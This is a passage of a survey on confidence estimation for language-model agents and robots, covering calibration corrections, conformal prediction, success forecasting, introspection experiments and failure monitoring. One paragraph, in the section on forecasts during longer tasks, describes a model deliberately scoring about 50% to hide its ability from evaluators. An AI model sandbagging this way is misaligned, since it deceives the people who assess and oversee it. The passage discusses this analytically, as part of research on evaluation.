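Engineers can also combine agreement with self-checking. BSDetector, a method Wang and Zhang describe, gives agreement a weight of 0.7 and the model's own verdict a weight of 0.3. A verdict of "correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. An answer with an agreement score of 0.6 that the model judges correct gets a confidence score of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72.

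### Classifiers and ensembles

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can collect a model's answers, record the activations that accompany each one, mark the answers right or wrong, and train a small classifier (a probe) to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to running the model. Some researchers instead train a probe to predict semantic entropy, so that they can estimate it from one answer instead of ten.

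Lin and colleagues cite evidence that activations contain information about errors and unanswerable questions that does not appear in the model's text. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals, learns any mistakes in its labels, and may not work on tasks unlike those it was trained on. In the 120 core papers of their survey, Lin and colleagues found no test of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict the correctness of an agent's actions in a long task, so it would be unwise to assume that it can.

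An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same job. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised the approach for neural networks in 2017. It applies as readily to a robot's vision system as to a language model. The program runs every member and averages their predicted probabilities. The entropy of the average has two parts:

Entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between models

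If two models answering a yes-or-no question both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, their average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats and no disagreement. If one model is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The distinction can affect what a system should do next. Lin and colleagues associate ambiguous requests with asking the user for clarification, and missing knowledge with looking something up or passing the question on.

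Training several large language models is expensive, so researchers often train several small sets of additional parameters for one model. The resulting versions have most of their parameters in common, and therefore make many of the same errors. A different second model may help more. Wang and Zhang describe research in which comparing a model's answer with that of another model, even a weaker one, added useful information to that from repeated sampling. Members of an ensemble can still agree on an action that fails because a website or sensor returns bad data.

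### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Engineers have several ways to relabel confidence values using past results. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2017, uses a single number *T*. For a confidence value *c*, it divides the log-odds by *T*:

ln(*c*′ ÷ (1 − *c*′)) = ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)) ÷ *T*

With *T* = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. When there are several options, the same method divides the network's raw scores by *T* before turning them into probabilities. The engineer chooses the *T* that makes the corrected probabilities best fit the past outcomes.

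One number cannot correct every pattern of error. Take again the system that succeeds on 70% of the tasks it rates at 90%, and on 30% of those it rates at 50%. Setting *T* to about 2.6 turns 90% into 70%, but 50% stays at 50% for any value of *T*. A logistic mapping, also known as Platt scaling after Platt's work of 1999, adds a shift:

ln(*c*′ ÷ (1 − *c*′)) = *a* × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)) + *b*

Here *a* ≈ 0.77 and *b* ≈ −0.85 correct both groups. The same mapping can turn other scores, such as semantic entropy, into probabilities if the score replaces the log-odds on the right-hand side. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as raw confidence rises, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

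These corrections depend on the past cases resembling the new ones. That is hard to ensure for an agent, whose circumstances at step 40 may look nothing like those at step 2.

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of correcting a probability, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. For a multiple-choice question, the procedure can work as follows:

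1. Take 99 past questions with known answers. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so that a high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. In general, for *n* past cases and a permitted error rate α, use the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own score does not exceed that threshold.

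If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A model that gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.2 would return both cities. The guarantee is:

Probability that the set contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted together. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its sets are larger and less useful.

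The argument requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Independent cases from one unchanging source satisfy this. Even then, the guarantee applies only on average. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, a system could include the right answer for 97.5% of the easy ones and only 60% of the hard ones, and still reach 90% overall.

Open-ended text has no short list of options, so researchers have adapted conformal methods to decide when to stop collecting candidate answers or which claims to remove from a long answer. These methods are harder to apply to agents because an agent's steps are not exchangeable. Each step depends on earlier ones, and the agent's own actions change the situations it meets later. Treating each whole task as one case can restore exchangeability if the tasks keep coming from the same source. Lin and colleagues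 describe extensions for changing conditions and limited departures from exchangeability, but conclude that standard conformal methods do not directly cover fully history-dependent behaviour.

### How the methods perform

No single method has been best across recent comparisons. Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. Methods that combined several signals did well under most conditions, but none was best throughout. Kernel language entropy did best on the multimodal models, with the highest AUROC for 11 of 12. It refines semantic entropy by measuring how similar answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups. P(True) came second and closed the gap for the largest models.

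These tests concern single answers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, examined whether the methods still work when an agent must complete a task in several steps. They used five models and four sets of tasks, including simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They applied the self-assessment methods, P(True) and stated confidence, to the full record of an attempt up to the agent's last action. To measure agreement, they ran each task three more times and compared the runs. One measure counted the kinds of action that two runs shared and divided this by the total number of kinds that appeared in either run. If one run looked up and cancelled an order while another looked up and refunded it, they would share one kind of action out of three, for a score of 0.33.

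| Method | Extra runs of the task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment of the record | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.603 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | 3 | 0.686 |

The averages use the best variant of each method for each model and set of tasks, which favours methods with many variants. Self-assessment had only two variants and requires only one extra question, so its result is impressive. Repeating the task gained little on average and is often not an option. As Lin and colleagues point out, an agent that has sent a message or deleted a file cannot repeat the run without changing the environment again.

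Token probabilities were unreliable because an engineer has to combine the values from many steps, and the result depended on how this was done. For one model on telecoms tasks, averaging over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first step gave 0.228, far worse than guessing. Self-assessment also varied. Two models each completed 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.659 for one and 0.356 for the other. These two figures are imprecise because there were only 50 airline tasks, but the variation is a good reason to test a method on the intended model and task before relying on it.

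### Confidence during an agent's work

Lin and colleagues studied how stated confidence changes as an agent works. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and its estimate of the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by searching Wikipedia articles, with a limit of six steps. In another, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did simulated household chores with a limit of 50 steps, in 512 and 416 attempts respectively. They compared four estimates of the chance of success: the agent's stated estimate, that estimate after isotonic regression, the product of the agent's confidence in each action so far, and the output of a logistic model whose only input was the step number. Each cell below gives the ECE, calculated over all steps, followed by the AUROC.

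| Estimate of success | Wikipedia questions, Qwen2.5-32B | Household chores, Qwen3.5-9B | Household chores, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's statement | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| Statement after correction | 0.028 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.549 | <0.001 / 0.498 |
| Product of action confidences | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

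On the household chores, the step number predicted success better than the agent's own statement did, in both calibration and discrimination, for both models. This agrees with Hathidara's results. Llama tended to report a higher chance of success at steps of attempts that failed than at steps of attempts that succeeded, so ranking steps by its statements was worse than ranking them at random. On the Wikipedia questions, the differences between the two predictors could have arisen by chance.

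Correction greatly improved calibration but not discrimination. Llama's corrected statements had a nearly perfect ECE because the fitted curve was almost flat, giving about 11% at every step whatever the agent said. In a further analysis of the Wikipedia attempts, 25 with known outcomes were enough to improve calibration in about three quarters of trials, and 200 were almost always enough, but more data did not improve the ranking.

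The agent's calibration also changed as an attempt went on, which the overall figures do not show. On the Wikipedia questions, its stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Attempts still running at a late stage are more likely to fail, and the agent did not lower its estimate enough to account for this. Correcting the estimates with a single curve reduced the overall ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. All the models in the study became more overconfident towards the end.

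The problem persisted with a stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of the same Wikipedia questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but the ECE of its stated chances of success was 0.248, about twice Qwen's. Ranking attempts by these stated chances still worked better than ranking them by step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495 because most attempts were similarly short.

The agents' stated confidence was also high for the actions that caused their first errors, averaging 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama on the household chores.

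Multiplying the confidence in each action can misestimate the chance that all of them succeed, even when each confidence is calibrated, because the outcomes may depend on each other. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated, but the product is 25%, while the true chance of completing both is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the true chance is zero. In practice, overconfidence may matter more than such dependence. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single questions to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where the model's errors were measurably linked, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the link.

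Lin and colleagues present their experiments as a demonstration of how to evaluate confidence, not as a ranking of methods. They did not test semantic entropy, probes or ensembles, and they used a leading commercial model only on the short task. The results still set a minimum standard for confidence estimates in agents. An estimate should predict success better than the step number does, and it should be checked separately at early and late steps.

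### Why calibrated models produce false facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated language model must generate false statements at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no one can work out from other facts.

The proof uses a statistical rule known as the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a large body of text concern birthdays mentioned only once. The rule then predicts that about 20% of the birthday statements in further text from the same source will concern birthdays the model has never seen. Calibration here means that the model produces statements with a given probability only if, on average, they occur with that probability in real text. A model that repeated only the birthdays it had seen would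 produce them too often, so a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to unseen ones. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. In outline:

Rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

In the simplest version of Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with 99% probability over the training data, the corrections are 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, and 7 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of training documents. The first is negligible when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, but birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the correction is 0.82 and the bound is useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't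 know", and its first correction for birthdays is only 2 ÷ 364. With 100 million training examples, 20% of them facts seen once, and perfect calibration, its bound on the error rate is about 18%.

The result applies to models that have just been trained to predict text, since that training tends to produce this kind of calibration. Some other systems can avoid false statements entirely. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never states a falsehood because it answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The theorem implies that this program cannot be calibrated as a text generator, but its users don't need its replies to be as varied as its training data.

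A system that is allowed to abstain can use calibrated probabilities to avoid false statements. If a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, it might give each date a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%. Picking a date at random would almost always produce a falsehood, but a system with any sensible confidence threshold would decline to answer. The theorem limits what a model can safely generate by sampling from its probabilities, but the system can still check those probabilities before it answers.

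A model that abstains answers fewer questions, and the success of abstention depends on discrimination, the model's ability to tell the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. The theorem does not guarantee that a real model has this ability. It also does not explain every false statement, because Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear repeatedly in its training text or on arithmetic, where it could learn the rules.

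## Predicting success before starting a task

Predicting failure before a task starts can prevent a failed attempt, because a dispatcher can keep a robot at the depot or an engineer can give the job to someone else. A robot that plans with an explicit model of its surroundings can estimate its chance of success by simulating the task many times. Language models usually have no such simulation, so researchers prompt them directly to predict whether they will succeed.

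### Simulating the task in advance

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for predicting success before a task starts, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It applies mainly to machines that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state, and the rewards. In the paper's running example, a truck must carry doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who does not know how the planning software works has to decide whether to send the truck. The framework gives the dispatcher scores for up to five factors.

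| Factor | What it measures | A change that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the machine has turned the user's wishes into the right goals and rewards | The dispatcher gives new instructions that the software may have misread |
| Model and data validity | How well the machine's model matches the real world | The model divides time and space more coarsely |
| Solver quality | How close the plan comes to the best one the model allows | The planner has time to examine fewer possibilities |
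| Expected outcome assessment | How favourable the plan's likely outcomes are | The truck must make an extra stop, or the deadline is tighter |
| Historical performance and experience | What past attempts at similar tasks suggest | The truck has failed on the same roads before |

To calculate the outcome-assessment factor, the machine simulates its plan many times and records a result *z* for each run, such as the total reward. A person sets the lowest acceptable result, *z*\*. The calculation then weighs the gains above this standard against the shortfalls below it:

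Gains = Σ (probability of *z*) × (*z* − *z*\*), for results above *z*\*

Shortfalls = Σ (probability of *z*) × (*z*\* − *z*), for results below *z*\*

Outcome score = (gains − shortfalls) ÷ (gains + shortfalls)

The score ranges from −1, when every simulated run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. The general formula raises both sums to a power that controls how sharply the score changes around zero.

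Suppose the truck receives 1,000 points for reaching the customer, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each time step on the road. In 100 simulated runs, it arrives after four steps 60 times and after eight steps 20 times, and the gang catches it after three steps in the other 20 runs. The results are 600, 200 and −1,300 points. With a standard of zero, the gains are 0.6 × 600 + 0.2 × 200 = 400, and the shortfalls are 0.2 × 1,300 = 260. The score is (400 − 260) ÷ (400 + 260), or about 0.21.

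This is a modest score for a truck that delivers in 80% of the runs, because the failures bring such large losses. If the dispatcher raises the standard to 400 points, which requires delivery within six steps, the score falls to −0.52 even though the truck and its plan stay the same. When only success or failure matters, the machine can ignore the size of the gains and losses, and the score becomes 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of meeting the standard. The truck then scores 0.6 against the original standard.

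If the machine reported its expected reward instead, a figure of 140 points would mean little to a dispatcher, because engineers can multiply all the rewards by ten without changing the truck's behaviour. The outcome score would stay the same if they rescaled the standard too. However, a single score doesn't show the kind of risk involved. A 90% chance of gaining 100 points with a 10% chance of losing 600 gives a score of 0.2, and so does a 10% chance of gaining 1,350 with a 90% chance of losing 100. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest calculating the score for several standards.

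A good plan can still have a low outcome score. In one simulation, the truck followed the best plan its model allowed and scored below zero, because the gang caught it slightly more often than it arrived. The solver-quality factor assesses the plan itself. A truck rarely has enough computing power to find the ideal plan, so engineers train a separate model beforehand to predict how well a slower, trusted planner would do on a given task. The truck compares its own plan's expected results with that prediction.

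Both calculations treat the machine's model of the world as correct. If the model wrongly keeps the gang on the main road, the simulated runs will too, and the forecast will be too optimistic. The model-validity factor should detect such errors, but Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality.

People can still make good use of these two scores. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022), 255 paid online participants decided whether to dispatch the simulated truck on 40 tasks. Those who saw one or both scores earned substantially more points than those who saw neither. Their reported trust rose less, and they took about as long to decide. However, the simulation matched the planner's model, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

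### Asking a language model for a forecast

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt. In a separate run, it wrote the program, and automatic tests marked the result. The researchers switched off extended reasoning so that a model could not solve the task in its hidden reasoning before making its forecast.

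Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a failure after a confident prediction would have severe consequences. Most models were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones, which also seemed better at making this distinction. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, and several of their models distinguished the tasks better than most of the Claude models.

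In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in the model's context. For most of the models, the researchers drew the contracts in equal proportions from 271 tasks that every model could solve and 193 that none could. Two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received a slightly adjusted selection.

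Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every contract. The expected profit depends on how well a model separates the two kinds of task:

Expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. One that accepted 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones would earn 20 cents.

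Some models learned from their failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gradually accepted fewer contracts, reached the ideal acceptance rate of about one half by the fifth contract, and increased its profit. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude's discrimination did not improve, so its profit rose mainly because it became more selective. At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above the true success rate of 50%.

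The models' decisions were roughly rational given these inflated forecasts. Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, then looked for the confidence threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group. A simple threshold rule reproduced nearly all the decisions. The threshold also indicates a model's attitude to risk, because a rational agent at the threshold gains equally from accepting and declining:

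*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Here *p* is the threshold, *w* is the profit so far, and *u* is the value the agent places on a given profit. A threshold of 50% means that losing a dollar matters as much as gaining one, while at 70% the loss matters about 2.3 times as much (0.7 ÷ 0.3). All the models were risk averse in this sense, so a small drop in stated confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

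This result may overstate how much the forecasts guided the decisions. The prompt required the percentage and then the decision in a single reply, so the number a model had just written may have influenced its decision, whether or not it reflected the model's earlier information. Barkan and colleagues also chose the thresholds to fit the decisions they were explaining. Still, the results suggest that the models lost money mainly because their forecasts were too high, not because they misunderstood the stakes.

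### Forecasts during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether forecasts improve once a model has begun work. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified test set, with up to 70 tool calls per repair. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success.

Most of the models did not forecast better as they learned more about the task. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing repairs they would complete from repairs they would fail, because their confidence grew quickly on the ones they would complete. This ability then fell below its starting level as their confidence also grew on the ones they would fail. Several of them recovered some of it when asked to reflect on the submitted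 repair.

Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Once an attempt had finished, Barkan and colleagues kept counting its last forecast, so differences in attempt length did not distort these comparisons.

Poor forecasting can also make some kinds of deception harder. Suppose a model tries to hide its ability by scoring exactly 50% on a test. It has to choose which questions to get wrong on purpose, and it will also miss some that it predicted it would get right. An overconfident model would therefore score well below its target, which evaluators might notice.

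### Judging whether a task needs a tool

Agents face a narrower forecasting problem whenever they choose between relying on what they already know and using a tool such as a search engine. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, built a benchmark for this choice called KAware. It has 310 tasks that need tools throughout, 398 that need none, such as translations and summaries, and 368 that combine the two. A model first lists the tools a task would need, without carrying it out. In a separate run, it works normally while the evaluators record the tools it calls. They compare each list with the correct one:

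Score = number of tools in both lists ÷ number of tools in either list

If a task needs only a weather service and the model names a weather service and an encyclopaedia, it scores one half. On a task that needs no tools, the model scores 1 if it names or calls none and 0 otherwise, so its average score on these tasks is the share on which it names or calls none. The table gives this share for six of the 18 models, along with how often they completed the tasks correctly.

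| Model, on tasks that need no tools | Named no tool | Called no tool | Completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 32.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.7% | 41.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 44.7% | 14.5% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.9% | 17.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.3% | 18.6% | 96.0% |

All 18 models scored above 96% at naming the tools for tasks that needed tools throughout, so their main difficulty was recognising when they did not need a tool. Even when they recognised this, they did not always act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a tool on 94% of the tasks for which it had correctly named none.

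GPT-5.5 named and called unnecessary tools more often than GPT-5, but it completed more tasks correctly. KAware counts every unnecessary call as an error, including calls an agent might make to check its work. Unnecessary calls waste time and money, but they are weak evidence that an agent misjudges its own ability.

The correct lists are also the same for every model. A tool counts as necessary if it does something language models generally cannot do, such as fetching live data or reading private records. A model can therefore score well from general knowledge of language models, without knowing anything specific to itself. Li, Yue and colleagues add that using GPT-5 to generate and carry out the tasks may have affected its results.

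*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of abilities in 18 models. In one test, a model answers a difficult question and then reports whether it can solve it. Thirty-six people, in three groups, also answered 153 of the benchmark's questions. The best model narrowly outscored every group overall, but even the lowest-scoring group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and 50.6% on self-awareness.

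Neither gap measures forecasting ability alone. The metacognition score includes a questionnaire in which models rate how well statements describe them. For the self-awareness comparison, the researchers left out two of the four tests and fixed people's score at 100% on a third, recognising one's own writing. Part of the larger gap therefore comes from this setup.

None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in KAware are GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, while AwarenessBench stops at the GPT-5 generation. Newer models have not consistently made better forecasts, so current models need to be tested separately.

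### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty

A model can forecast its success without knowing anything about itself. A programming task with a long specification and several obscure software libraries looks difficult to any programmer, and a model that gives such tasks a lower probability of success will distinguish its successes from its failures better than chance. The contracts experiment doesn't show whether the models relied on this kind of judgment or on self-knowledge. Nearly all of them could solve one set of tasks but not the other, so judging which tasks are hard for language models in general would have been enough.

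*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special relationship people have with their own mental states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical version for machines, in which a system introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper contrasts this with a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and correctly reports a fever. Anyone who saw the thermometer could have made the same report.

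There is good reason to ask an agent to predict its own success if its forecasts rely on information that outsiders cannot easily obtain. If they rely only on how difficult the task looks, an engineer could get equally good forecasts from a separate model, perhaps a cheaper one.

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each token is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) describes cases in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly inferred its temperature. The paper used these cases to illustrate a concept and did not measure accuracy. Song and colleagues later tested whether models can report their temperature by asking four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy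 sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting.

They then compared each model's reports about itself with other models' judgements of the same sentences. The models predicted their own temperature settings no better than another model's, and did no better than guessing at either. This is good evidence that models can appear to introspect when they are only interpreting their own writing. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its token probabilities. The network can infer the temperature only from the resulting text, whereas uncertainty about an answer can affect the calculation itself.

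### Tests based on choices

Psychologists study confidence in animals by letting the animals decline difficult trials. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this approach to 17 language models, using questions about science and general facts. In the Delegate Game, the model sees how a simulated teammate performed on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible as a team. The model never states its confidence. Ackerman had already recorded its answers to the same questions, and tested whether it tended to keep the ones it had answered correctly.

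A model could also choose by how difficult a question looks. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length, answer type and, for the science questions, human-rated difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly, but the highest partial correlation (the association left after these controls) was only 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the remaining variation in their choices.

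Delegation was more strongly linked to the models' earlier uncertainty. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman measured the entropy of the probabilities a model had given to the options. The partial correlation between this entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, which suggests that the models use some internal signal related to uncertainty. They often relied at least as heavily on how hard a question looked, and sometimes misjudged this. Several models, for example, delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

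The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate a particular answer. The prompt tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the prompt says only that the earlier answer was lost:

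Adjusted change rate = (change rate when told "wrong" − change rate when told "lost") ÷ (1 − change rate when told "lost")

A model that changes 30% of its answers when told they were "lost" and 65% when told they were "wrong" scores 0.5, because the increase of 35 percentage points is half of the largest possible increase, 70 points. The best models scored about this high. A higher change rate could also come from choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise. Ackerman tested each explanation on multiple-choice questions, using models that supplied token probabilities. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose changes could not be explained in any of these ways on both question sets.

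This result still does not meet Song and colleagues' definition, because if a question has a tempting wrong answer that many models give, another model could guess it too. The pattern also differed from what Ackerman would expect of a person. Someone who can predict their earlier answer should avoid it most reliably when they are sure what it was, but the models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain.

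### Tests inside the model

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) looked for an internal signal directly by comparing the confidence Llama-3.1-8B stated with the uncertainty in its answer probabilities, measured in a separate run. The two agreed better than chance even before the model was trained for the task. Fine-tuning the model to decide whether to answer or delegate also improved its stated confidence, although the training examples contained no confidence values. This suggests that stating confidence and deciding whether to delegate draw on the same information.

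The researchers then altered the model's activations along directions associated with certainty. Its confidence reports changed while its accuracy stayed largely the same, so the signal influences the reports. They tested only one fairly small model, and the signal could be an estimate of the question's difficulty, calculated from text that any reader can see.

Ackerman also cites an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They showed models a series of sentences, each labelled with how strongly the model's activations had pointed in a chosen direction. The models then had to label new sentences or shift their own activations towards a requested label. They had some success at both tasks, and did better when the direction had a clear meaning. An outsider might learn to predict such labels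 from the meaning of the sentences, so the result does not by itself establish that models have privileged access to their activations.

Two studies discussed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) address the outsider problem more directly. In one, fine-tuned models predicted their own outputs better than another model could, in line with the evidence that Steyvers and Peters cite. In the other, researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for factors such as a product's features. The weights the models later reported correlated with those that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. The models could not have worked out random weights from common sense, and they could not see their earlier choices. However, they may have recalled a fact about the weights stored during training, without monitoring the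 decision itself.

### Two readings of the evidence

Language models may have real but weak self-knowledge. Their choices follow their own uncertainty even when studies control for visible difficulty, and changing an internal signal changes the confidence they report. Models may use this signal poorly because training has also given them other habits. For example, Ackerman found that OpenAI's models were often biased against delegating, even when the teammate was better.

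Alternatively, forecasts may rest mostly on how hard a question is, which any capable observer could judge. Statistical controls account only for the cues that researchers thought to measure, and an internal signal can represent a question's difficulty as easily as the model's own ability. Developers may also have trained some models to recognise the kinds of question they do badly on, which Ackerman could not rule out.

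The evidence suggests that, for short questions, models combine a weak internal signal with heavy use of visible cues. For longer tasks, it is still unclear what the forecasts are based on, because the contracts and software-repair experiments did not compare a model's forecasts with those of an equally informed outsider. Researchers could settle this by taking two models that succeed on different tasks and asking each to forecast both models' results. If the forecasts draw on self-knowledge, each model should predict its own results better than the other model does.

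Someone deciding whether to delegate a task may not care what an accurate forecast is based on, but the basis matters when an easy-looking task exposes a weakness peculiar to one model. A forecast based on how hard the task looks will miss that weakness, even if it has worked well on ordinary tasks.

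## Monitoring progress and detecting failure during a task

A forecast made before a task cannot account for a camera that develops a fault halfway through, or a person who moves a block just as a robot reaches for it. To detect such problems as they happen, the robot can check whether its designers' assumptions still hold, compare events with its own predictions, or look for inputs unlike its training data. A language model controlling a robot can also judge progress directly from what it observes, but a test published in November 2026 shows that it often misjudges the effects of its own actions.

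### Checking the designers' assumptions

A robot's control programs rely on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues monitor these assumptions for early signs of failure. One of their examples is a simulated robot that must reach its charger within a time limit. One program makes a map from an overhead camera, another plans a path, and a third drives the wheels. The mapping program assumes that the image is up to date and that the robot is the only blue object in view. The planner assumes that nothing else moves, and the driving program assumes that the robot goes straight when told to.

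The method has five steps:

1. The designers write a small program, called an alignment checker, for each assumption they can test. It reports how well the assumption currently holds. They add a few progress checkers, such as average speed and the share of the distance covered, to catch problems that the alignment checkers miss.
2. The robot smooths the alignment readings so that a single odd one has less effect. Each new value is 0.3 times the previous value plus 0.7 times the current reading.
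3. It compares the resulting list of numbers with lists recorded during past runs and selects the most similar ones, its "nearest neighbours". Each neighbour has a scaling factor, which is the time the robot actually needed from that moment on, divided by the time its planner had expected.
4. It uses each neighbour's factor to predict how long the current run will take.
5. It gives more similar neighbours more weight, and adds up the weights of those that predict a finish within the time limit. The total is its probability of success, and a threshold such as 50% turns this into a verdict.

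The prediction in the fourth step is:

Predicted total time = time elapsed + planner's estimate of the time remaining × neighbour's scaling factor

Suppose the robot has been driving for 60 seconds, has a limit of 220 seconds, and plans a route that should take another 100. Its three nearest neighbours have factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted total times are therefore 180, 210 and 260 seconds. The first two are within the limit and their weights add up to 0.8, so the probability of success is 80%. The past runs show how much harm a noisy camera does, so nobody has to work it out in advance.

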